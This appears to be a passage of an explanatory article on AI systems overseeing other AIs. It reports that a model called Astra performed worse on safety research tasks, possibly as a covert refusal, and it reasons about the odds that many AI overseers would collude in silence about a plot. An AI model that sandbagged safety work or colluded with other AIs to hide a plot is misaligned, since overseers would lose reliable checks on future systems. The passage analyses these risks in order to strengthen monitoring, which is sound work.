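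Marcus Williams of OpenAI says the company has no evidence that the behaviour was strategic, so this may not be a case of an AI protecting other AIs from scrutiny. He offers the simpler explanation that Astra finds these tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. The difference grew by half when researchers told Astra to be careful, which fits his explanation fairly well. Even if the behaviour wasn't strategic, an AI that does safety research badly could leave people with worse overseers for the next generation of AIs.

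If some AIs did plot, their numbers could work against them. Suppose that 50 AI overseers would all have to keep quiet, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%.

But 50 copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all make the same decision. The chance that they all stay silent would then be close to 95%, so a few overseers with different training could help more than many copies. Even overseers from rival companies might not differ much, because developers train on much of the same text from the internet. That is how Sydney, the hostile personality of Microsoft's chatbot, turned up in other companies' models.
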